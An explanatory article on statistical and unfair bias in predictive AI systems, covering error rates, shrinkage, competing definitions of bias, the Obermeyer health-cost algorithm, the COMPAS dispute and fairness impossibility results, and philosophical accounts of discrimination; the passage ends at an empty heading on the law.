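# Statistical bias and unfair bias in AI systems, and how deployment and feedback create bias

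## What does it mean to call an AI system biased?

An AI system is biased when its outputs differ systematically from some standard. The word "bias" has two main uses. Statistical bias is a systematic gap between a procedure's average result and the true value or another statistical benchmark, and it implies no moral judgement. Unfair bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats or affects people that is wrong by a stated moral or legal standard. A system can have either kind of bias without the other.

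The word "bias" was originally neutral. In *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, Ghosh and Wilson (2025) trace it to the Old French *biais*, a slant, and to the English game of bowls, where unevenly weighted balls curved as they rolled. They write that the idea of bias as a bad thing in statistics possibly began with Ronald Fisher, who used the word for the difference between an estimate and the true value of a quantity.

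AI researchers use the word in both ways, often without specifying which. In *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026) sorted the abstracts of 6,520 papers that mention bias into topics, using a program that groups words occurring together. Of the 18 topics they kept, some concerned discrimination, while others treated bias as a parameter that engineers tune for better performance. Abstracts are a rough guide to what an author meant by a word, so a smaller study by Ghosh and Wilson may be more informative. They read 189 papers on slanted or harmful AI outputs, nearly all about aspects of human identity such as gender and race, and found that 155 gave no working definition of bias beyond a mathematical one. A reader would most expect an account of what makes a difference objectionable in papers like these, which are about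 people.

### From records to decisions

Most disputes about bias concern systems that predict something about a person so that an institution can decide what to do. For example, a college with limited places on a training course wants to know which applicants will complete it. The college has records of past students' school results and work history when they applied, and of whether they finished the course. Developers run a learning algorithm on these records, called the training data, to adjust the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit the recorded outcomes as well as possible. The Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, a glossary by European and American experts, calls training on labelled data of this kind "supervised learning". The label here is "completed" or "did not complete".

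For a new applicant, the model returns a score, say 0.72, that estimates the person's chance of completing. To turn scores into decisions, the college chooses a threshold and recommends everyone who scores at or above it. A lower threshold lets in more people who will drop out, and a higher one turns away more people who would have finished. Data alone cannot settle where to set the threshold, because that depends on how much the college minds each kind of mistake.

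Suppose 1,000 people apply and, for now, that the college could learn how each of them would have done, including those it turned away. It could then compare its decisions with the outcomes in a table called a confusion matrix.

| | Would complete | Would not complete | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recommended** | 450 (true positives) | 50 (false positives) | 500 |
| **Not recommended** | 150 (false negatives) | 350 (true negatives) | 500 |
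| **Total** | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Accuracy, the share of predictions that were right, is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. The other rates that matter for bias come from the same four cells:

- The base rate is the share of the group that truly has the predicted outcome: 600 out of 1,000, or 60%.
- The selection rate is the share that receives the decision in question, here a recommendation: 500 out of 1,000, or 50%.
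- The false positive rate is the share wrongly flagged among people who do not have the predicted outcome: 50 out of 400, or 12.5%.
- The positive predictive value is the share flagged correctly among everyone flagged: 450 out of 500, or 90%.

The false positive rate and the positive predictive value are easy to confuse because both involve the 50 false positives. The false positive rate divides by the people who would not complete, and the positive predictive value by the people the college recommended. "Flagged" means that the system predicted the outcome. The arithmetic is the same whether a false positive helps or harms the person. In this example it helps the applicant, who gets a recommendation because of a mistaken prediction. In a system that looks for benefit fraud, it puts an innocent person under investigation.

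Auditors often compare groups using the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the college recommends 50% of urban applicants and 40% of rural applicants, the impact ratio for rural applicants is 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.80. The ratio shows that the selection rates differ, but whether the difference is unfair depends on moral and legal tests.

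### The bias of an estimate

Scores and rates are estimates, and in statistics the bias of an estimate has an exact definition. Write θ for the true value and θ̂ for the estimate. Then

bias = E[θ̂] − θ

where E[θ̂] is the average of the estimate over all the samples that chance might have produced. An unbiased estimate is right on average. It need not be close to the truth on any one occasion: a scale that reads five kilos too heavy half the time and five kilos too light the other half is unbiased, and nobody would want to use it.

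For this reason statisticians also look at the mean squared error, the average of the squared distance between estimate and truth. It splits into two parts:

E[(θ̂ − θ)²] = bias² + variance

The error of an estimate, θ̂ − θ, is the sum of two terms. The first, θ̂ − E[θ̂], varies from sample to sample and averages to zero. The second, E[θ̂] − θ, is the bias, which is a fixed number. Squaring the sum gives the square of each term plus twice their product. The product averages to zero because the first term does, so the mean squared error is the variance plus the squared bias. A procedure can therefore become more accurate by taking on some bias, provided that its variance falls by more than the squared bias adds, which is known as the bias-variance trade-off.

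Suppose a college wants to estimate completion rates by district, and one small district has only 10 past students on record. The district's true completion rate is 0.80, which the college cannot know, and the rate over all students is 0.60. The obvious estimate, the share of those 10 students who finished, is unbiased, but its variance is 0.80 × 0.20 / 10 = 0.016, and one student's outcome changes the estimate by ten percentage points.

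The alternative is to pull the estimate toward the overall rate, as though the college had 10 further records from the district with a completion rate of 0.60:

estimate = (10 × observed rate + 10 × 0.60) / 20

The average estimate is (8 + 6) / 20 = 0.70, so the bias is −0.10 and the squared bias is 0.010. The observed rate counts for half of the estimate, which cuts the variance to a quarter, 0.004. The biased procedure is therefore more accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.014 compared with 0.016 for the unbiased estimate.

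Statisticians call this technique shrinkage and trace it to work by James and Stein in 1961. In general, the group's own data get a weight of n / (n + λ), where n is the number of records and λ is the strength of the pull, also counted in records. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) uses this formula, with λ set to 50, to stabilize the error margins for 12 groups in survey data. As n grows, the weight approaches 1 and the pull fades. For a district with 1,000 records, the same true rate of 0.80 and the same λ of 10, the bias is about −0.002, and the mean squared error is about 0.00016 with or without the correction.

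The error depends on how strong the pull is. At the extreme, called complete pooling, the college would ignore each district's own records and give every district the overall rate. As *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) points out, such an estimate has a small variance but may have a large bias when the groups truly differ, and the mean squared error is typically lowest somewhere between no pull and complete pooling. In the small district, complete pooling gives an error of 0.04, two and a half times that of the raw share. A pull of 4 records would have been best, with an error of about 0.011, but the college would need to know the true rate to work that out, and the true rate is what it is trying to find. In practice, analysts choose the strength by trying several values and checking each against records they have held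 back.

The same shortage of records affects attempts to measure fairness. An error rate for a small group depends on very few people in one cell of the confusion matrix. *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023) describes a COVID-19 risk model for which some groups had fewer than 10 people in the false-negative cell, so a standard method gave highly variable estimates of their error rates. The paper's new methods gave a useful estimate for Black patients from 11 false negatives, but the margin of error for American Indian and Alaska Native patients was still too wide.

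Shrinkage is one case of something that no learning method can do without. Any finite set of records is compatible with countless rules that disagree about the next case, so a method must favour some rules over others before it can predict anything at all. Computer scientists call this built-in preference inductive bias. Dietterich and Kong made the point in 1995, in a passage that Jarrahi and colleagues quote: without bias, every possible future outcome would be equally likely. (Neural networks also contain adjustable constants that engineers call "biases". These have nothing to do with either statistical or unfair bias.)

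### What the correction does at a cut-off

Now suppose the college uses its estimates to waive the entrance interview for applicants from any district with an estimated completion rate of at least 0.75. The small district should qualify, because its true rate is 0.80. If the college uses the raw share, the district qualifies when at least 8 of its 10 past students finished, which happens about 68% of the time. With the corrected estimate, at least 9 must have finished, and the chance drops to about 38%. A district with the same true rate and 1,000 records qualifies almost every time.

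So the correction that made the estimate more accurate also tends to exclude the small district. Mean squared error measures how far the estimate is from the truth, not which side of the cut-off it falls on or what happens to the people in the district as a result.

Shrinkage pulls a small group's estimate toward the average, so it disadvantages small groups only when they are better than average. If the district's true rate were 0.40, shrinkage would raise its estimate to 0.50 on average. Without the correction, however, a district of 10 with a true rate of only 0.60 would qualify by luck about 17% of the time, instead of about 5%. The college has to choose between underrating strong small districts and admitting more weak ones by luck.

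A model can produce a similar effect without anyone drawing up a list of districts. Developers commonly use regularisation, a penalty that discourages a model from fitting the fine detail of its training data. *Underestimation Bias and Underfitting in Machine Learning* (2020) considers a case in which the desirable outcome, such as a job offer, is rare, and rarer still in the records of a minority group. If the penalty is too strong, the model ignores or under-represents those few good outcomes and predicts too few of them for the minority.

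Better statistical methods can fix some of these problems. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) reports an experiment in which the mix of groups in the training data differed from that in the population where the model would be used. A model trained under a fairness constraint beat an ordinarily trained model by 1.4 percentage points, but lost by 1.3 points once the comparison model included a shrinkage correction for the mismatch. The constraint's apparent advantage came from accidentally compensating for the unrepresentative sample. The paper still concludes that fairness constraints are necessary where equity is the goal, regardless of their effect on accuracy.

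The college is in that position, and its calculations are correct. Whether applicants from the small district have grounds for complaint depends on whether the college owes them the most accurate estimate it can make on average or the same chance as equally able applicants from larger districts.

### Bias as deviation from a standard

One way to keep different kinds of bias apart is to name the standard whenever we use the word "bias". The philosophers Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias simply as deviation from a standard. An estimate that deviates from the true population value has a statistical bias, and a judgement that deviates from a moral norm has a moral bias. Legal, social and psychological biases are defined in the same way. The same thing can therefore be biased by one standard and unbiased by another.

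Their example is a self-driving car whose developers collected all its training data in Pittsburgh. The car has learned local habits, so it is biased relative to driving across the United States, but the same car may not be biased relative to driving in Pittsburgh.

Statistical bias can still be evidence of moral bias. Danks and London give the example of two American professions whose make-up differs from that of the population. Women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. The engineering figure raises the suspicion that something is keeping women out, and the history of workplace discrimination against women strengthens it. The speech pathology figure might also reflect something wrong, in this case to the disadvantage of men. Settling either case requires a moral standard for who ought to hold these jobs and facts about how people came to hold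 them, neither of which can be found in the percentages.

Sometimes no system can satisfy every standard at once. Some characteristics, such as gender, should not count in a given decision but do carry statistical information about the outcome. A developer must then either break a moral or legal norm by using the characteristic or accept a statistical deviation by leaving it out. Danks and London say that in such a case it is no longer clear what "unbiased" means, because the word suggests an end state that nobody can reach. They also describe a harder case, in which gender is correlated with a trait that is relevant to the job and unobjectionable but difficult to measure, and they leave open whether an employer may use gender as a stand-in for that trait.

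On this account, many biases need no correction, and some are used to correct others. A developer who knows that the data are biased in one direction can bias the algorithm in the opposite direction so that the two offset each other. Danks and London accept that so neutral a definition takes away most of the word's force. They consider the bare accusation that an algorithm is biased uninformative until the accuser names the norm, the size of the deviation and the reason for objecting to it.

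### Bias as unfair discrimination

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum had taken the opposite course two decades earlier. In a 1996 article that Ghosh and Wilson credit as the first to address bias in computer systems explicitly, they reserved the word "bias" for systems that "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some people in favour of others. Discrimination must meet both conditions to count, so their definition excludes isolated unjust decisions and consistent differences in treatment that are fair.

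The two definitions apply differently to the small district. Danks and London can call the college's corrected estimate biased by a statistical standard, then ask whether that bias is a problem. Friedman and Nissenbaum would have to decide whether the district's applicants suffer an injustice before calling the estimate biased. Their usage is closer to ordinary speech and keeps attention on the people affected. Its drawback is that two people who agree on every measurement may still disagree about whether there is any bias, because they have different views about fairness.

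Friedman and Nissenbaum also sorted bias by where it comes from, and researchers still use their three categories. All three could turn up at the college:

- Preexisting bias comes from society and is there before the system. If past teachers neglected rural students, fewer of them finished, and the training data record that faithfully.
- Technical bias comes from the design. The pull toward the overall rate, together with the cut-off at 0.75, would be an example if the result is unfair.
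- Emergent bias appears only once a system is in use. The college might move its course to the evenings, when buses no longer run to the villages, and go on using a model that learned from daytime students.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) keeps this division in slightly different terms, placing preexisting bias in the data, technical bias in the design of algorithms and systems, and emergent bias in the organisational processes that use them. Developers cannot rely on tests on the original data to reveal emergent bias, because the conditions that produce it did not exist when they collected the data.

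### The European definition

European policy started with one approach and later moved toward the other. In 2018 the European Commission asked 52 experts, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, to write ethical guidelines for AI. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) defined bias as a prejudice for or against something or somebody that may result in unfair decisions. According to the draft, humans are biased and may inject their bias into the AI systems they design, mainly through the choice of training data.

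The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), published after a consultation that drew more than 500 comments, gives a much broader definition. It defines bias as an inclination "towards or against a person, object, or position", which "can be good or bad, intentional or unintentional". *Glossary of human-centric artificial intelligence* (Estévez Almenzar, Fernández Llorca and colleagues, 2022) reprints this definition for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Bias can come from human prejudice or the way people collect data, but it can also arise through personalisation or online learning, in which a system keeps adapting as people interact with it. Another source is use in limited contexts, which give the system no chance to generalise. The guidelines call bias that leads to discriminatory or unfair outcomes "unfair bias", and they require developers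 to avoid only this kind: "Unfair bias must be avoided".

This is close to the position of Danks and London, with a separate name for the cases that worried Friedman and Nissenbaum. The full phrase in the final text, "inclination of prejudice", is somewhat awkward because it is odd to call a prejudice good. But the definition allows for bias that no person introduced, which the explanation in the draft did not mention.

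The glossary also gives other definitions of bias, and they do not agree. One, from a draft international standard, defines bias neutrally, as a systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people or groups in comparison to others. Another calls an estimator biased when a systematic error keeps it from converging to the true value, which is a stricter condition than the usual one. With 10 records, the college's corrected estimate has a bias of −0.10, so it misses by ten percentage points on average. It still would not count as biased under this definition, because it converges to the true value as its bias shrinks to about −0.002 with 1,000 records and vanishes in the limit.

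### Intention and fairness

The expert group's phrase about good and bad, intentional and unintentional bias contains two separate distinctions. Some intentional biases are good and some are bad, and the same is true of unintentional ones, though people often assume that an intentional bias must be unfair and an accidental one must be excusable.

A statistical bias can be deliberate and fair. Danks and London imagine a system that will help allocate health care in a population where the present pattern of care is unjust. To avoid preserving that pattern, its developers might train the system on data that reflect the pattern they think is right. This introduces a statistical bias to avoid a moral one. Whether it succeeds depends on whether the developers' idea of the right pattern is sound, which people will dispute.

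A bias can also be accidental and do nobody any wrong. Suppose last year's course was unusually easy, and the college's model therefore overestimates every applicant's chance of completing by two percentage points. If the college simply fills its places from the top of the ranking, the order of applicants does not change and the same people get in. (With a fixed threshold the error would matter, because a few more applicants would pass.)

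Bias that is both deliberate and unfair is the easiest kind to explain. For example, an admissions officer might tell the developers to take ten points off the score of every applicant of a certain religion.

Bias that is both accidental and unfair is harder to find. The small district may be an example, if the college owes equally able applicants an equal chance. The statistician who chose the correction wanted better estimates and got them. The administrator who set the cut-off at 0.75 may never have heard of the correction. Neither meant to keep anyone out, so an investigator who looked only for a motive would clear them both. Finding the problem would require comparing how often small and large districts with the same true completion rate qualify.

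## When is a statistical difference unfair?

The size of a statistical difference between groups and the accuracy of the system that produced it are not enough to determine whether the difference is unfair. A system may predict its target equally well for every group and still deny one group help that its members need.

### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing, appointments and coordination to patients with complex needs. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such algorithms to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used.

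The researchers studied primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to produce a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. Patients' own doctors considered whether to enrol those between the 55th and 97th percentiles. The researchers also had the patients' medical records, so they could compare each score with the patient's actual health in the year the score was meant to predict.

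Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia at the same score.

The reason was that the developer had trained the algorithm to predict the next year's medical costs, which it did about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but poorer patients may lack the transport, child care or time off work they need to get care. Black patients may also receive less care because they mistrust the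 health system or because of how doctors perceive them. In one randomised trial, Black patients took up more preventive care when they saw a Black doctor.

The algorithm was therefore nearly unbiased in predicting cost but badly biased as a measure of illness. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* calls this problem "label bias", which means using a biased stand-in for the outcome developers would ideally predict. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) describe the model as "competently predicting the wrong thing" in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*.

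Cost was an understandable choice because the programme aimed partly to save money, insurers already had the data, and sicker people cost more on average. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it also judged them by how well they predicted cost. A developer who checked only that kind of accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swap required knowing how ill each patient turned out to be, which no hospital knows in advance.

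To measure what a better target could achieve, the researchers trained three new models on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the rest in a separate experiment. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. Ragnedda and Ruiu say the rise to 46.5% came from a closer measure of need, but the models trained on such a measure produced a much smaller increase.

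Changing the target from costs to chronic conditions meant that the highest-risk group accounted for more of the illness but less of the spending. The patients whom the cost model ranked highest accounted for 16.5% of all costs and 10.5% of all active chronic conditions. For the model of chronic conditions, the figures were 12.1% and 14.8%. A hospital that wants to save money might reasonably choose the cost model, but a hospital that says it is looking for the sickest patients has little reason to prefer it.

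Doctors corrected only a small part of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and enrolling those with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%.

When the researchers told the developer what they had found, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. It also found that Black patients had more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores, with an excess of 48,772. The researchers and the developer then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They hoped to build the improvement into a future version, though Obermeyer and colleagues warned that other developers might not respond similarly.

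### Why fairness measures conflict

People can agree on what a tool should predict and still disagree about whether it is fair. Suppose a court uses a tool that flags defendants who are likely to be arrested again within two years, and everyone agrees that rearrest is the right thing to predict. The court sees 1,000 people from each of two groups. The base rate of rearrest is 50% in group A and 20% in group B.

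In both groups, the tool flags 80% of the people who will be arrested again (its true positive rate), and 80% of the people it flags are arrested again (its positive predictive value).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Not arrested again | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

Someone who will stay out of trouble is four times as likely to receive a mistaken flag in group A as in group B. This follows from the arithmetic. Write p for the base rate, PPV for the positive predictive value, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate, the share of people with the outcome whom the tool misses. In a group of N people:

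1. The number of people with the outcome is pN, and the tool flags a share 1 − FNR of them. True positives therefore number pN(1 − FNR).
2. Among flagged people, a share PPV are true positives and a share 1 − PPV are false positives. There are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true positive.
3. The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the (1 − p)N people who do not have the outcome.

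Putting these together gives

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

For group A this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20, and for group B it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.05. The last two factors are the same for both groups, so the whole gap comes from the first factor, which depends only on the base rate.

The court can equalise the false positive rates if it gives up one of the other equalities. It could flag more people in group B until it has flagged 160 of the 800 who will not be arrested. If the tool still catches 160 of the 200 who will be, only half the flags in group B are correct, and a judge should take a flag less seriously for that group. Alternatively, the court could lower the false positive rate in group A to 5%. To keep 80% of flags correct, it could then flag only 125 people in that group, 100 of them correctly, and would miss 400 of the 500 who go on to be arrested.

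### The dispute over COMPAS

This conflict became a public controversy in 2016 over COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, and its developer, Northpointe, labelled scores of 1 to 4 "low" risk.

The news organisation ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them with later criminal records. It treated every score above "low" as a prediction of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports a false positive rate of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for White defendants. The false negative rate was 28% for Black defendants and 48% for White defendants. The tool's errors therefore tended to overstate the risk posed by Black defendants and understate the risk posed by White defendants.

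Northpointe replied that COMPAS had about the same positive predictive value for both groups. ProPublica's own tables support this. Among defendants with higher scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants reoffended. Other critics preferred calibration, which requires people with the same score to be equally likely to reoffend whatever their group. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder by Flores and colleagues, concluded that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias in COMPAS.

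Both sides had measured something real. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used the equation above to show why they disagreed. In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. Because these base rates differed, a tool with equal predictive values for both groups had to have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both. If COMPAS had had the same predictive value and false negative rate for White defendants as for Black defendants, the false positive rate for White defendants would still have been only about 27%, so the difference in base rates can account for most of the gap that ProPublica found.

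ProPublica's dataset also included too many reoffenders. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that this error raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error affected the predictive values but barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's central finding still holds. Each of those two rates is calculated only among people with the same outcome, so extra reoffenders do not distort the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags.

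### What the impossibility results rule out

Chouldechova's result concerns decisions at a chosen threshold. If two groups have different base rates but the same positive predictive value, they cannot also have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. The only exception of practical interest is a tool that never flags anyone wrongly, because its false positive rate is zero in every group. Any two of the three measures can still be equal across the groups, as the court example shows.

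Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 0.7, 70% have the outcome, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
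- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold together only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. To see why, let a be the average score of people with the outcome and b the average score of people without it. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

p = p × a + (1 − p) × b

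which rearranges to p(1 − a) = (1 − p)b. Balance requires a and b to be the same in both groups. If a is less than 1, then p/(1 − p) equals b/(1 − a), which is the same number for both groups, so the groups must have the same base rate. If a is 1, then b must be 0, and the scores separate the two kinds of people perfectly.

Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a system can come close to satisfying all three conditions only when the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem applies to any method of assigning scores, so replacing the algorithm with a judge would not remove the conflict.

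Neither result shows which measure to give up, because that depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. Chouldechova considers a simple policy under which flagged defendants receive the longer of two sentences. Among defendants who will not reoffend, the difference in average sentence between the groups then equals the difference in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two sentences. With ProPublica's rates and a flag that adds 12 months, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about two and a half months more on average than White defendants who would not have. If flagged defendants instead received drug treatment or help with housing, the same false positives would be a much weaker ground for complaint, and the people whom the tool missed might have a stronger one. Amsterdam later had to make this kind of choice for a model that selected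 welfare applications for investigation.

The results also take the recorded outcomes as given. ProPublica counted people as reoffenders if they were charged with a new crime, and police do not watch every neighbourhood equally closely. If police are more likely to catch one group for the same conduct, part of the measured difference in base rates comes from the labels, as happens when cost is used to measure illness. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) points out that a classifier can satisfy calibration or equal error rates and still preserve a bias in the outcomes. The equation therefore explains why ProPublica and Northpointe reached different answers from the same data, but it does not show that COMPAS is fair.

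### Four accounts of what makes a difference wrong

Choosing between measures requires a view of why some statistical differences are unfair. Philosophers and lawyers have offered several such views, and a hiring example shows where they differ.

A call centre uses a model with no information about gender to predict which applicants will stay for two years. One of the strongest predictors is a gap in work history. People with gaps really are more likely to leave, and this is equally true of men and women. Of 1,000 men and 1,000 women who apply, the model recommends 500 men and 350 women, an impact ratio of 0.70. Most of the difference arises because more women than men have taken time out to look after children. Some women have gaps because earlier employers illegally dismissed them when they became pregnant.

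#### Unequal treatment

On the simplest account, discrimination is wrong because it treats people differently based on their group. Thomsen, in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, says that a system directly treats groups differently when it uses group membership as a variable. The call centre has done nothing wrong by that test, because a man and a woman with the same history get the same score. That would change if a manager had deducted points from women, or had chosen work gaps as a criterion in order to keep women out.

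This account gives employers a clear rule, but ignoring a characteristic can produce errors. In Broward County, ProPublica found that 61.2% of men with a high COMPAS score reoffended, compared with 47.5% of women, so the same score overstated women's risk relative to men's. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but the county did not use it. Someone who thinks equal treatment always requires ignoring gender must accept that a judge will overestimate the risk many women pose.

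#### Unjustified unequal effect

On a second account, based on consequences, a rule that is the same for everyone can still be wrong if it disadvantages one group without a good enough reason. Whether the call centre has such a reason depends on facts outside the model. If ignoring work gaps would raise the share of recruits who leave early from 30% to 31%, the rule's benefit to the firm is small and its harm to women is large. If it would raise the share to 50%, the firm has a much better case. It also matters whether the firm could keep more staff by other means, such as offering predictable shifts.

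Thomsen argues that indirect discrimination is bad because of the harm it causes, rather than because of the inequality itself. The argument is a version of the "levelling-down" objection. The call centre could equalise its selection rates by rejecting another 150 men at random. The impact ratio would rise to 1.00, but no woman would be better off and 150 men would be worse off. Thomsen raises the same objection to requiring equal accuracy or an equal balance between types of error. A rejection does more harm to someone with few other options, so the same number of rejections can be worse for one group than for another.

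The levelling-down objection is strong against parity as the only goal, but weaker against people who value both equality and welfare. They can accept that levelling down makes things worse overall and still think the original distribution was unfair in some way. Parity measures also remain useful in practice, because a low impact ratio is a good reason to look for harm even if it is not what makes the harm wrong.

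#### Compounding past injustice

On a third account, whether a difference is unfair depends on how it came about. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman has argued that people have a reason not to compound earlier injustice by making a wrong someone has already suffered the ground for a further loss. The call centre's model does this to the women whose employers dismissed them for being pregnant. Its accuracy is no defence, because the earlier wrong created the gap it detects. Women who freely chose to take time out would have a weaker complaint on this account, although the model cannot distinguish the two groups.

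*Algorithmic Decision-making, Discrimination and Disrespect* (Sahlgren, 2020) describes a similar worry about structural discrimination, that a system can reproduce disadvantages caused by past discrimination even without ill intent or statistical error. This account explains better than the others why accurate predictions can be objectionable. Its weakness is its breadth. Past injustice has influenced school results, savings, health and home addresses, and an employer that refused to use anything so affected would have little information left to use. A workable version must specify how much one employer must give up to avoid adding to wrongs that others committed.

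#### Disrespect

The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson holds that discrimination is wrong when it fails to respect people as moral equals or as individuals who direct their own lives. Sahlgren applies a modified version of this theory to algorithms, looking at the harm they do, the demeaning message they may express and the stigma they may reinforce. Under this account, it matters a great deal what the call centre does after it learns of the impact ratio. Managers who see the figure and do not bother to look for an alternative treat women's interests as less important than their own convenience. Recruiters who come to regard mothers as unreliable reinforce a stigma that also affects women in other jobs.

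The account also explains why some arbitrary patterns trouble us less. Suppose the model instead gave low scores to people who apply late at night. They might have cause to complain that the rule is silly, but society does not treat them as lesser people. An awkward consequence of the account is that discrimination may demean nobody if it stays secret. Sahlgren accepts that, in limited circumstances, secret algorithmic discrimination could be morally neutral on this theory, but responds that secrecy is still objectionable because trust and accountability depend on openness. This may not satisfy rejected applicants who never learn why they lost the job. Their loss is the same whether or not anyone told them the reason, so an account based on harm or compounding handles their case better.

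### Whose idea of justice?

*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* objects to much of the public discussion of bias on the basis of these disagreements. It considers a bank whose algorithm lends less often to members of an ethnic minority. The gap disappears once the bank accounts for income, assets, education and credit history, but these differ between groups because of discrimination in schools, housing and work. Some people would call the algorithm unbiased because it correctly estimates who will repay, while others would call it biased because it widens an unjust gap in wealth.

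The paper argues that anyone who publicly calls such an algorithm biased is also demanding that somebody fix it, stop using it or compensate people. When the demand is backed by power, as in laws, official guidelines or activist campaigns, the speaker should be able to justify it to every reasonable person. According to the paper, the prevailing accounts of bias fail this test because they assume that justice requires some form of equality between groups and that any action that contributes to an unjust situation is itself wrong. The paper considers both ideas contested and says that imposing them on people who reasonably disagree is authoritarian. It would call an algorithm biased only if one could publicly justify the claim that its use wrongfully causes or worsens unjust inequality.

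It counts a disagreement as reasonable only if both sides reason flawlessly, have equally good evidence and are adequately motivated by moral concerns. Many actual disputes about algorithms would not meet this standard, because one side has made a mistake or lacks information. For example, the health algorithm's users wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, so they could recognise that it had failed by their own standard without accepting any theory of equality.

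The bank loan is a harder case, and the paper's argument has a questionable consequence there. The paper says that when reasonable people disagree about what to do, the least demanding reasonable theory should prevail, which for the bank probably means carrying on as before. But refusing someone a loan is also an exercise of power, and the rejected applicant may reasonably disagree with the principle behind it. The paper needs to explain why those who want to change a policy must justify themselves to everyone while those who apply it need not. The paper is stronger on the need for clarity. Danks and London wanted accusers to name the norm that a biased system breaks, and the bank example supports this, because unless critics name the norm, the bank cannot know whether they are disputing its calculations or its duties.

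### Can an algorithm itself be biased?

Some AI researchers also resist talk of biased algorithms because they think that data or people can be biased but an algorithm is only mathematics. In *Fuck the Algorithm*, Stinson (2022) argues that this is a mistake. She uses "algorithm" to mean a set of rules for a particular task, and rules that are harmless for one task can discriminate in another.

Her simplest example is alphabetical order. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area used it to assign children to online classes. They could not hire teachers quickly enough, so classes at the end of the alphabet started late. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks. Nobody intended this, and the list of names contained no errors. In US census data, 6.8% of people who identify as Asian or Pacific Islander have a surname beginning with X, Y or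 Z, compared with 0.75% of White people.

Stinson contrasts this with a university exam that also seated students alphabetically. Nearly all of the roughly 80 students in the last section were Asian, but their hall had the same light, paper and desks as the others. The sorting was equally uneven in both cases, but it disadvantaged only the schoolchildren. Better data would not have helped them, because the sorting already used their correct names.

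Stinson extends the point to statistical biases in the design of algorithms, such as those in recommender systems and academic search engines, which influence what people read and whom researchers cite. A tendency that engineers regard as purely technical matters morally when the system uses it to distribute something people need or value. One could reply that in Toronto the boards' use of the list was wrong, not the list itself. Stinson can accept much of this, because she treats where a bias is and who is responsible for it as separate questions. The location matters more to an engineer looking for something to fix. The boards could have assigned pupils by lottery, and the delay would then not have fallen mainly on one ethnic group, even with the same shortage of teachers.

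### What the law prohibits

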